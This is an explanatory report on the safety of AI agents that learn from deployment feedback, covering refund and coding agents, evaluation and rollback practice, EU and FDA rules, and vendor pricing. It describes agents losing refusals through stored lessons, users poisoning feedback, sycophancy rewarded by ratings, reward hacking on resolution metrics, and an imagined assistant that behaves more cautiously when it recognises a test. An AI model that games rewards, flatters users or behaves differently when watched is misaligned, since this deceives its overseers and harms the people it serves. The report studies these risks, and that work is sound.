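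Weights and memory probably differ in this way because they change differently. A training step adjusts many weights slightly, so a loss of safety builds up over many steps, whereas a new memory entry can affect every similar request as soon as the agent stores it. Regular testing is more likely to catch a gradual decline in time.

The evidence on self-training has since become more mixed. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six models trained themselves with methods of this kind. The share of successful attacks rose in three models, in one case from 15.6% to 24.1%, and fell in the other three, in one case from 19.2% to 12.8%. But five of the six became less resistant on a test based on Shao and colleagues' misleading histories. Self-training doesn't always weaken refusals, but it seems to make models more likely to follow whatever earned a good result.

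Shao and colleagues also studied agents that rewrite their own procedures. One method improved an agent's programming by having it write three solutions and pick the best. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. A reviewer would have found nothing suspicious in the new procedure.

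When agents built tools for themselves and reused them on a later, more sensitive task, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. When they adopted code from public projects in which the researchers had hidden malware, the best model refused 7.3% of the time. These two figures are weaker evidence that learning makes agents less safe, because an agent that writes insecure code or overlooks malware would do so before it had learned anything. Learning makes the problem worse mainly because the agent keeps the faulty tool and uses it again.

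### False results

Someone could deliberately try to corrupt an agent through feedback, as the customer who gave Shao and colleagues' agent a high rating did unintentionally. When an agent learns from feedback, everyone who can leave feedback has some influence over how it treats others.

Earlier research on tampering with language models mostly assumed an attacker with access to part of the training process. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines users who can only rate the model's answers, but whose ratings may change the answers everyone else gets. Han and colleagues also found that real user feedback is occasionally adversarial.

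A small share of bad training data can make a model less honest on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into otherwise clean training data. When the wrong answers made up 1% of the data, one model's dishonesty rate on non-medical questions was about 30 percentage points above its original level. They trained the model directly on the wrong answers, though, and false ratings might have a weaker effect.

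False results are also hard to distinguish from honest ones that happen to mislead. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored lesson that is harmless in itself may become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely than the original case justified. For example, "Refund this customer without a photograph" could be a sensible note about someone who has shopped at a store for ten years. If the agent applied it to every customer, fraudsters could exploit it, whether one of them had planted the rule or the agent had generalised by mistake.

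### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users offers some built-in protection against reward hacking. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is nothing else to check that score against. Real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempt at reward hacking effectively alerts developers to a flaw.

The argument depends on the user noticing the problem, disliking it and responding in a way that reaches the developer. Some harms are much more likely to meet these conditions than others.

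| Harm | What the user notices | Likely effect on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Needless questions, broken tool calls | The work isn't getting done | Complaints, usually at once |
| A false report of success | Nothing, until the booking or refund fails to appear | Good ratings now, perhaps a complaint later |
| Insecure code | Usually nothing | None, until somebody attacks it |
| Flattery, support for a false belief | A pleasant or convincing answer | Often better ratings |
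| An undeserved refund, help with something harmful | What they asked for | Better ratings |

Cursor's argument is right about the first row, which includes much of what can go wrong with a coding agent. But although real use supplied the evidence of Composer's needless questions, engineers still had to monitor the rate of edits, which was not part of the reward, to notice the problem.

The GPT-4o update also gives the argument some support. The trial with a small number of users had looked favourable, but within two days of the full release, OpenAI knew from early use that something was wrong. Some people do recognise flattery, and users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) blamed it on training with human ratings or on a business decision to keep them engaged.

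In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with live conversations, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers.

Real ratings of Claude allow a comparison between harms that users notice and harms they don't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. A few of these conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often said they regretted it, but above average where people had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

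The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, the table is consistent with people giving lower ratings for harms they recognise and higher ratings for some harms they don't.

Developers can soften this effect by not training on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people would prefer. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing answers by its scores made little difference to how common harmful influence was.

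Cursor's argument is also stronger for software than for most other work. Sharma and colleagues found potentially harmful influence in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and far less in those about software development. People who ask for code usually find out if it doesn't work, but not if it is insecure.

The refund agent is in a worse position than Composer because the customer rates the refund but the shop pays for it. A customer who receives $62 that she isn't owed has no reason to report the mistake. If the shop trains the agent on her rating, the mistake will count as a success, and the only evidence of the mistake will be in the shop's accounts.

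## Testing, approving and undoing what an agent has learned

If a shop tests its refund agent in April and then lets it learn from customers until July, the test results describe an earlier version of the agent. They may still be roughly right, or the agent may have picked up a habit that would have failed the April tests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over the next six months, it changes through ordinary use, with no need for an attacker. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes skilled at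 exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses, and most of them turn out to have legitimate purposes, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

CodeBot is invented, but Shao and colleagues measured a similar loss of refusals in a coding agent that had only stored lessons from ordinary programming. Their result is relevant to the scope of the problem, which the Oxford article limits to changes in the weights because an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory. But someone must first notice the harm, and until then a test run before the agent stored the document is as outdated as one run before a change in the weights.

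Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, therefore count memory as well as weights. They describe an agent's reply y to a message x as a draw from

p(y | z, x)

where z is the agent's internal state, including its memories, its weights and the conversation so far. Every new conversation with a fixed agent starts from the same z, so a test of one copy tells the operator about all of them. A learning agent's z depends on its history. If a vendor runs refund agents for 2,000 shops and each has its own memory, the vendor has 2,000 different agents to test, and tomorrow they will have changed again.

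Safeguards that run alongside the agent can go out of date too. Developers calibrate monitors on the version of the agent they release, so a monitor may raise alarms about requests the agent has since learned to handle well, or miss new kinds of failure.

### Forecasting how an agent will change

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that an operator should ideally test an agent after every change, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose agents that learn often and separately for each user. They propose to study the paths along which an agent can develop.

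Evaluators would put many copies of the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, and let them learn over many simulated sessions. Some copies would meet ordinary customers and others people trying to corrupt them. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning while they tested the copies' skill and safety. Otherwise, the agent could learn from the test questions how to pass the tests.

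The records would show how often ordinary use leads to a bad result and could also train a *predictive monitor*, a program that estimates how an agent will behave after its next inputs, given its current state. For the refund agent, it might warn that another week of customers like this week's would probably bring the refusal rate for false claims below 90%. The closest working example the paper gives is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single conversation.

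One way such forecasts may fail is that small differences between agents may grow quickly, as they do in weather. If the gap between two nearly identical agents doubles every week, and a forecast becomes useless once the gap is a thousand times the original measurement error, the forecast lasts about ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 weeks, because the gap grows tenfold in that time.

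An agent may also settle into one of several stable patterns. A refund agent with mostly generous decisions in its memory will retrieve generous precedents, grant more refunds and store those too. One that starts with strict decisions may become steadily stricter. If every copy in the sandbox happens to start out generous, the evaluators will never see the strict pattern, so even many good runs can't prove that there is no bad pattern.

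Nobody knows how common these problems are in real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to measure this using today's memory systems. They also suggest that developers design agents to be predictable, for instance by letting them learn only as far ahead as forecasts are reliable, and by pausing or reversing learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

### Whether a fixed agent is safer

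Behdin and colleagues reject the case for fixed agents, which is that an operator can test one thoroughly, list its failures and establish limits on its performance before anyone relies on it. They argue that the world changes, so a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs people to repair it, which brings its own risks. They add that a learner could adapt to new safety rules without a developer training a new model from scratch.

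People who argue for fixed agents overstate what testing can do. Nobody can try every message a customer might send to a language model, and a test reveals little about the kinds of request it leaves out. But a fixed agent has a statistical advantage, because all of its cases are evidence about the same agent. If it handles 10,000 refunds in a month without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three puts the rate of that failure at no more than about 0.03%. If the agent changes every night, each version handles only about 330 refunds, and the limit for any one version is about 0.9%. Earlier refunds are still some evidence about the current version if the nightly changes are small, but the shop would need evidence that they are.

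Behdin and colleagues' reply also has weaknesses. An agent can get worse without becoming dangerous. If a courier changes its scan format and the refund agent passes more claims to staff, for example, the shop mostly loses time. A new kind of fraud is more serious because it costs the shop money every day until somebody acts.

Human repairs can go wrong, as Anthropic's changes to Claude Code did, but the learner that Behdin and colleagues recommend also needs human oversight. They advise operators to monitor its performance and safety continuously and to keep a fallback policy that can take over if it misbehaves. If that fallback is a fixed agent, it will become outdated like any other fixed agent.

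They also cite a large body of research on safe reinforcement learning, including *shielding*, in which a separate component blocks actions that would break a formal rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that such methods need a mathematical description of the task that does not transfer well to general-purpose models. A shield could easily enforce "never refund more than the customer paid", but nobody has a comparable formula for "don't help someone deceive a third party".

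Most importantly, even the trustworthy reward that Behdin and colleagues assume can be accurate about refunds and contain no information about safety.

Operators can let an agent propose changes and release them only after testing, so that it still learns but each version stays fixed while in use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends roughly this in *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*. It advises operators to collect feedback on every interaction but to test changes to prompts and configuration offline and release them gradually. It opposes self-modification at runtime because noisy feedback can make an agent worse, and a bad automatic update reaches every copy in use. AWS offers no measurements to support this advice and sells tools for following it, but the reasoning holds for any agent whose copies share a memory or weights.

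### One lesson on its way to release

The refund agent has written down its lesson from the grinder case, which is to ask about disputes before refunding a card payment. The harness stores the lesson with the ticket and the card issuer's notice, where live conversations can't access it.

Staff first replay the failure by restoring the grinder conversation to the moment before the payment and having a simulated customer continue it. This customer will admit to the dispute if asked. Because the model's replies vary, staff run the conversation twenty times with the lesson and twenty times without it. If the agent asks about disputes in eighteen runs with the lesson and in none without it, the lesson works in this case. The agent must find the lesson through its own memory search, because a lesson pasted into the prompt would pass the test even if no live search would ever retrieve it.

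The regression tests then check for side effects, such as the agent asking about card disputes when the customer paid with a gift voucher. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google Cloud that automates this check. The system keeps learned corrections as rules with exact conditions, in a separate layer that edits the agent's output. A program confirms that a new rule matches the case it was written for and counts the other stored cases it matches by mistake. If it finds any mistaken matches, a language model adds narrower conditions and the program checks again. After three failed attempts, the system sends the rule to an expert with a warning.

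Omran and colleagues say that this loop guarantees a rule's correctness, but the loop examines only a sample of cases. A rule that matches none of 50 sampled unrelated cases could still misfire on up to about 6% of all unrelated cases, or 600 refunds a month in the shop.

Safety tests have to cover the agent with its whole memory, because a lesson that is harmless on its own can weaken refusals when combined with others. The shop should compare each version with the original agent as well as with the previous version. If each release is allowed to lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, twenty releases can lower it by twenty points without failing a test. The Oxford Martin article calls a limit on total change a *drift bound* and suggests running a full evaluation when an agent crosses it. The tests should also include legitimate requests, since an agent can improve its refusal score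 by refusing every request.

A person then approves or rejects the lesson. In Agent Gym, an expert in the business must approve every rule, and several people must consent to permanent changes to the agent or its rulebook. A person can also improve a lesson's wording in ways that an automatic test probably would not. The refund shop's approver might notice that "ask whether they have disputed the charge" will puzzle customers who don't know the term, and rewrite it as "ask whether they have already requested the money back from their bank".

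The shop can next use the lesson in a small share of conversations. The right share depends on what the shop wants to detect. Suppose 2% of customers normally abandon their claims, and the shop wants to know whether the extra question has doubled this. It needs about 1,140 conversations with the question. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, collecting them takes more than two months at a 5% share and about two weeks at 25%. Double payments will take even longer to show up.

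After full release, the shop has to keep checking whether the lesson is having its intended effect. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* calls this validation the step that teams most often skip. AWS recommends tying each piece of feedback to the version of the agent that produced it. Otherwise the shop might credit the lesson with a fall in double payments that came from a quiet month. AWS also suggests sending reports of dangerous behaviour straight to a reviewer, so that they are not lost among many minor complaints.

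If the lesson proves harmful, staff can switch it off. Agent Gym makes this easy by giving each rule an on/off setting and backing up all the rules before any change. But before staff switch the lesson off, the agent may have merged it into another lesson, written new ones based on conversations the lesson influenced, or passed it to another agent. Restoring last month's memory would remove all of these, along with everything useful the agent has learned since.

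Removing a lesson doesn't remove its cause. If the card issuer's notice was wrong and stays on file, the agent may read it again and relearn the same thing, so blocking one bad refund doesn't show that the agent won't repeat the mistake later. Chen and colleagues' survey found that most work concentrates on admitting, retrieving and blocking stored information. There is little evidence on repairing the later effects of a bad update, or on testing an agent after it starts learning again.

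If the lesson would prevent three $62 double payments a day, each week of testing costs the shop about $1,300. That is a reason to test simple, reversible lessons quickly and reserve the slow process for changes that could do more damage. When a mistake is losing the shop money, staff can also handle card refunds while the tests run.

### When the lesson is in the weights

Replaying the failure and monitoring the results work about equally well whether the lesson is stored in memory or in the weights. Approving a lesson is much harder when it is in the weights. The approver can read the training examples, but a good set of examples may still produce bad behavior, so she has to rely on tests.

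The tests also have to cover more, since a weight update can affect the response to any request. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training isn't stored in a separate, protected part of the weights. It suggests building models with a stable part for safety and a separate part that learns, though nobody has a mature method for this. A limited release also costs more, because the shop has to run two models side by side.

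Nobody has a reliable method for removing one unwanted behavior from a model's weights while keeping the rest of what the model has learned. The shop can limit the damage by storing its training data and recording which episodes went into each update, so that it can retrain from the last good version without the episodes that caused trouble.

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually help. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those features were still present, and possibly detect a loss before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and the article treats tracking features as a model learns as an open research problem.

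### What researchers have measured

Most of the process above is based on reasoning and on practice with ordinary software, but ANCHOR, by Shi and colleagues, is a safeguard with measured effects. It supervises models that train themselves on coding problems they invent. A second model comments on the problems, reasoning, answers and test results, but doesn't supply solutions. ANCHOR condenses the comments and adds them to the trained model's instructions for later rounds.

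The researchers compared this with ordinary self-training and with self-training under a fixed prompt based on ANCHOR's own instructions. The fixed prompt shows how much of the benefit comes from general advice, with no supervisor watching. Averaged over the six models, their results are:

| | Successful attacks | Resistance to misleading histories | Coding score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
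| Before self-training | 18.0% | 59.8% | 54.7 | 28.6 |
| Self-training alone | 18.2% | 46.4% | 57.2 | 39.0 |
| With a fixed prompt | 17.2% | 51.2% | 57.2 | 39.0 |
| With ANCHOR | 14.9% | 60.6% | 57.6 | 38.8 |

The supervised models kept nearly all the skill they gained from self-training and were safer on average than models without a supervisor. The fixed prompt alone produced about a third of the safety benefit and costs almost nothing, so an operator should try it first.

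ANCHOR's effect varied widely across the six models, and two of them accounted for over half of the reduction in attacks. In the model whose attack rate had risen most during self-training, ANCHOR lowered the rate only from 24.1% to 22.5%, still well above its original level. A supervisor can therefore slow the loss of safety without preventing it, so the operator still has to test the result.

The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, while the supervisor had 30 billion. An operator whose agent already runs on the strongest available model can't give it a stronger supervisor. The models also trained on problems that a program could check, which makes learning much easier than it is in customer service. Shi and colleagues found that comments on these checked results helped most, but a shop often has no such results. More frequent supervision brought diminishing returns.

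Agent Gym has no comparable results. Omran and colleagues have built a working version that processes invoices, with a test suite for its components, but they do not report how many errors its corrections prevent or cause.

Such figures matter partly because the system reports a violation of the business rules only if three separate runs of a language model agree on it. If the runs are independent and each raises a false alarm in 10% of good cases, false alarms fall to 0.1%. But if each run catches 90% of real violations, all three agree on only 73% of them. The expert therefore sees fewer false reports but misses more real errors.

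### The law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since granting refunds in a shop is not one of the listed purposes, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

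The company responsible for a high-risk system, its *provider*, must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains this term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

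According to *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, changes that result from a system's continued learning do not count as substantial if they were "pre-determined by the provider and assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment". The provider must also describe them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

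The provider of the hiring agent can't list every lesson in advance, but it could describe the kinds of change it allows. For example, it could let the agent learn new names for the same qualification but not new reasons to reject someone, and it could require the accuracy of the agent's rankings for men and women to stay within two points of the assessed figures. The allowed changes would be much harder to describe for an agent that is free to rewrite its own instructions.

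CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work but allows more learning later. Under EU guidance on product rules, a provider that makes a substantial modification doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This favours storing lessons in memory over updating weights, because it is difficult to show that a weight update left anything unaffected.

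Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. One of CERRE's examples is a hiring system that a retailer periodically retrains on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy between demographic groups. If a shop makes a substantial modification to an agent supplied by a vendor, the shop becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 15(4) covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. Developers of high-risk learning systems must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and mitigate any that remain. The hiring agent could develop a feedback loop if it learned only from the people it recommended. To reduce this risk, its provider might have recruiters also interview a random sample of rejected applicants.

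These duties are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left Article 43(4) unchanged, but that rule has little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies on the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether a year of learning counts as a design change is unsettled.

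The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Makers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

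The FDA recommends that a plan for changing AI software have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For an agent that looks for fractures in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The protocol could require each new version to find at least as many fractures as the last on a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms. Looking for tumours as well would be a new use and fall outside the plan. The refund shop isn't bound by this, but it could write a similar plan for its agent, including a list of things the agent may never learn to change, such as the maximum refund.

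An approved plan for updating one system can still cause trouble in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk from surgery and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. A planned update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates based on a different group of patients from the one it was tested with, so it may miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it. The hospital would need to test the two systems together after each update.

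## Why vendors and operators want agents that learn, and what holds them back

The tests, approvals and records that make learning safer cost money. Companies will pay for them only if a learning agent earns or saves more than one that doesn't learn. The refund shop probably rents its agent from a *vendor*, a company that runs the same product for thousands of businesses. A lesson that benefits the shop may cost the vendor money, or the reverse.

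### Payment by result

Business software companies have usually charged for each *seat*, meaning each employee with a login. Several vendors of customer-service agents now charge for each case the agent resolves. One of them, Fin (called Intercom until May 2026), has a standard price of $0.99 per resolved conversation (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*).

Fin's rival Sierra negotiates what counts as a success with each business it serves, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. Zendesk, an older support software company, introduced a stricter definition on 18 May 2026. Zendesk waits 72 hours for the customer to write again, then has a language model judge whether the conversation satisfied the request. AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists a price of $1.50 per automated resolution, but Zendesk refers buyers to its sales staff for current prices.

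| Vendor | Price per case | What counts as resolved | When there is usually no charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | After Fin's last answer, the customer confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more | The customer asks for a person, or never answers Fin's clarifying question |
| Sierra | Negotiated, not public | Whatever the two companies agreed, such as a resolved conversation or a saved subscription | The case stays unresolved or goes to staff |
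| Zendesk | $1.50 in the marketplace listing | The customer is silent for 72 hours and a language model confirms success | Staff finish the case, or the model doesn't confirm success |

Payment by result gives the vendor a direct reason to improve its agent. If Fin's agent handles a million conversations and its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%, the vendor earns

1,000,000 × (0.60 − 0.50) × $0.99 = $99,000

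more. Its customers gain too, if their staff would have cost more than 99 cents per case. A vendor that charged a flat fee would earn nothing extra until it next negotiated a contract.

Sierra concludes that its interests match its customers' and that vendors that sell seats lose money when their agents work well. Sierra competes with those vendors, and its argument is weaker once they also charge for results. Zendesk's *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* describes the company's pricing as primarily seat-based and lists a popular plan at $115 per seat per month. If an agent takes over the 400 cases a month that one employee used to close, and the customer cancels that seat, Zendesk would lose $115 a month but could collect up to $600 for the cases at $1.50 each.

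Some evidence suggests that payment by result affects what agents learn. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Intercom trained its own model, Apex, with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports Fin's claim that its average resolution rate is 76% and rises by a percentage point a month. Better help articles, new features and better models from other companies could all contribute to that rise, so it doesn't show how much the agent learned from results.

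### When silence counts as success

Suppose that out of 100 customers, the agent helps 50, 10 give up and leave without saying so, and 40 ask for a person. Under Fin's definition, 60 of these cases are resolutions. The vendor could earn another $9.90 by solving ten of the 40 cases, or by frustrating ten of those customers until they leave. If the training reward uses the same definition, both changes get the same score, and the agent may learn whichever is easier.

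Sher confirms that Fin charges for a conversation when a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer. Fin can also be set to collect details from a customer before passing her to staff. Under Fin's terms, if she asks for a person but leaves without giving the details, Fin counts the case as resolved and charges for it, although the same terms say elsewhere that it does not charge when a customer asks for a person. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a narrower rule at the product's launch in 2023, when businesses paid 99 cents only if the user confirmed that the answer had worked.

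The pricing terms also discourage questions. When a customer stops replying, the vendor earns 99 cents if Fin guessed at an answer but nothing if it asked a clarifying question. Composer's reward had the opposite fault and taught it to ask too many questions. In sales, the vendor charges $9.99 when Fin hands over a promising prospect and $0.99 when it rules one out, so a vendor that trained its agent on revenue would teach it to hand over doubtful prospects.

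None of this shows that Fin's agent drives customers away or guesses on purpose. When Fin detects frustration, it hands the customer over without charging, and it cancels the charge if a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Fin reports the gains from its newer model, Apex 2.0, as *confirmed* resolutions, which don't include cases where the customer just stops replying, and advertises that the model asks for clarification instead of guessing.

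Zendesk has tightened its definition of a resolution. Under its 2024 rules, some automatic email replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered for 72 hours. Now a second model has to confirm that the agent satisfied the request. Zendesk (2026) calls this check independent, but Zendesk owns the model and earns money each time it confirms a resolution. The check also uses only the text of the conversation.

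The grinder refund would therefore meet both definitions, and the vendor would have earned its fee weeks before the card issuer's notice arrived. If the agent learned to ask about disputes, the shop would save $62, but the vendor might lose its 99-cent fee. A customer who is told that her refund must wait for the issuer's decision may ask for a person, and the vendor isn't paid when that happens.

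A shop that negotiates its own terms could have the vendor waive its fee for any refund that later turns out to be a double payment. Losing that fee would still be a weak incentive for the vendor, because the shop's loss is as large as the fees from 63 resolved cases. To give the vendor a strong reason to learn about disputes, the contract would have to make it bear part of the shop's loss.

### Data that rivals do not have

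A vendor's competitors can buy access to the same general model, but they can't buy the vendor's records of which answers worked. Fin's chief executive argues in *The age of vertical models is here* that a company using the same model as everyone else has no lasting advantage. The vendor with the most customers collects the most outcomes, trains a better agent and wins more customers. Cursor's training on its users' responses works on the same principle.

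Fin was resolving almost 2 million cases a week when it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Apex 1.0 as its main answering model. At one large gaming customer, which Fin chose as its example, the resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. But Sonnet 4.0 was no longer a leading model, and Fin reports that Apex 1.0's resolution rate is only 2.8% higher than those of the newer GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. Much of the improvement at the gaming customer may therefore have come from replacing an old model, which a competitor without any data could also have done.

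Fees for extra resolutions would not pay for this work by themselves. Fin had nearly $100 million in yearly recurring revenue, so a 2.8% higher resolution rate is worth about $3 million a year, or about $4 million if the company meant percentage points. Its 60-person AI group would cost $18 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, although the group also works on other things. The investment makes more sense if a better agent wins customers or costs less to run. Fin says Apex is far cheaper than the alternatives, and a vendor that charges per case keeps whatever it saves on computing.

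Salesforce has agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion, which suggests that such agents are valuable. Salesforce's announcement mentions Apex's resolution rates (Salesforce, 2026). But the price also covers an AI team and about 30,000 customers, so we can't tell from it how much the data are worth.

A large archive can also be missing many outcomes. Zendesk trained its platform on roughly 20 billion ticket interactions. These may be a good guide to how staff answer customers, but many tickets end before anyone can know whether the answer was right.

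The vendor benefits from pooled data more reliably than the operator does. Fin promised that models trained on resolved conversations would improve "for your business, and for every business using Fin". A small shop probably receives far more from pooling than it contributes, but a market leader with unusual expertise in spotting false claims might improve its competitors' agents.

### Buyers who are tired of repeating themselves

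Operators may want agents that learn because they are tired of correcting the same mistake. The best-known evidence is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT based on interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025), its main explanation for failed projects is that most systems don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time.

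The report became famous for the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes how it pushed down technology shares. The underlying numbers are less dramatic. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated AI systems built for a particular business task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. If these are shares of the same group, 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did reached production.

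Even this calculation is uncertain. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticizes the report for not giving the sample sizes behind its percentages or explaining how they relate. BigDATAwire quotes another finding from the report, that projects with outside partners reach deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones 33%. No mix of these two rates can average 25%, so the report must be using different groups or definitions of success.

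Marketing AI Institute criticises the definition of success as too narrow because it required measurable results from a system in use beyond the pilot stage. Goedecke argues that about 95% of difficult company software projects fail anyway. If he is even roughly right, a high failure rate is weak evidence that AI tools fail because they don't learn. Sanders adds that Project NANDA builds infrastructure for AI agents, which gives it an interest in persuading companies that current tools are inadequate.

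The interviews and survey are evidence that some managers complain about tools that forget, but they do not establish that an agent with a memory would have saved the failed projects. A manager who says "it keeps making the same mistake" might be just as satisfied if the vendor's engineers fixed the mistake themselves within a week.

Vendors have noticed the complaint. Zendesk sells its Forethought product as "self-learning AI" that improves in real time. In Karanam's *Continual Learning*, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory compares today's agents to brilliant employees who are always on their first day at work. He sells tools for training agents on their own usage and was speaking at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The vendors' enthusiasm suggests that they expect buyers to pay for learning, but it doesn't show how much learning improves buyers' results.

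### The cost of leaving

An agent that has learned a shop's business is harder to replace. Suppose its lessons prevent 75 mistakes a month that would cost $62 each, saving the shop $4,650 a month. If a new agent needs six months to learn them at a steady pace, the shop loses about half of the savings over that period, or about $14,000. The current vendor could charge up to $14,000 more in total than a competitor with an otherwise equal agent before the shop would gain by switching.

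Switching to a new agent is expensive even when the old one has learned nothing. Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing* says that setting up a Sierra agent costs $50,000 to $200,000 and takes 4 to 10 weeks, or several months for some large companies. Fin competes with Sierra, so it has a reason to make Sierra look expensive. Zendesk advertises that customers can add Forethought to another company's support system without migrating, which suggests that Zendesk also considers migration an obstacle for buyers.

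In this example, the agent's learned lessons add less to the cost of leaving a vendor than setup does. Those lessons could matter much more to a business with thousands of special cases, but there is little direct evidence that customers stay with a vendor because of what its agent has learned.

How much the shop loses when it switches vendors depends largely on whether it can take the agent's lessons with it. Lessons stored in a readable memory can keep much of their value with a different model, but the shop can't take lessons stored in the weights of a vendor's model. A vendor that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to store lessons where customers can't export them, and a buyer should ask for the right to export lessons before the agent has learned any.

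### Answering for mistakes

Payment by result protects a shop from paying for cases the agent fails to resolve, but does little about cases it resolves wrongly. If the agent pays out $62 by mistake, the vendor can lose its 99-cent fee under Fin's published terms, but the shop has lost the $62 and has to explain the payment to its auditors.

Explaining a mistake is harder if the agent has changed since it happened. The shop needs to know which version of the agent made the payment, which lessons it had read and who approved them. With a fixed agent, the shop can answer these questions for every case from one saved copy. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that when several learning systems work together, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". If the vendor trains the model, the shop writes the instructions and the agent edits its own memory, different companies may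 also control the three sources of error, and they could argue about who should pay.

Legal duties also limit learning in high-risk uses, where a provider has to describe permitted learning in advance. For ordinary customer service, there is little public evidence on how often liability or auditing stops companies from using learning agents. Contracts would be the best evidence, but vendors such as Sierra negotiate theirs privately. ITPro mentions a 2026 survey in which more than two thirds of customers lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI to deal with them. Such distrust gives operators a reason to want agents that are predictable, but also agents that stop repeating their mistakes.

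### Permission to use the data

Limits on the use of customer data are easier to document because vendors publish some of them. Fin trains on past conversations after removing details that identify people. It excludes existing customers that store their data in its European or Australian systems, that it has already allowed to opt out, or that have a business associate agreement, which is a contract US health-privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient records.

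These exclusions can make the agent worse for the customers they protect. A model that rarely learns from European conversations may handle European delivery rules or complaints less well, as Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of regions suggests.

Opt-outs also create a free-rider problem. A shop that opts out may still use a model trained on other shops' conversations, since Fin moved nearly all of its English-language chat and email traffic to Apex. Each shop therefore does best by keeping its data private while others share theirs. If most shops did this, the vendor would have little to train on, so vendors have a reason to make sharing the default.

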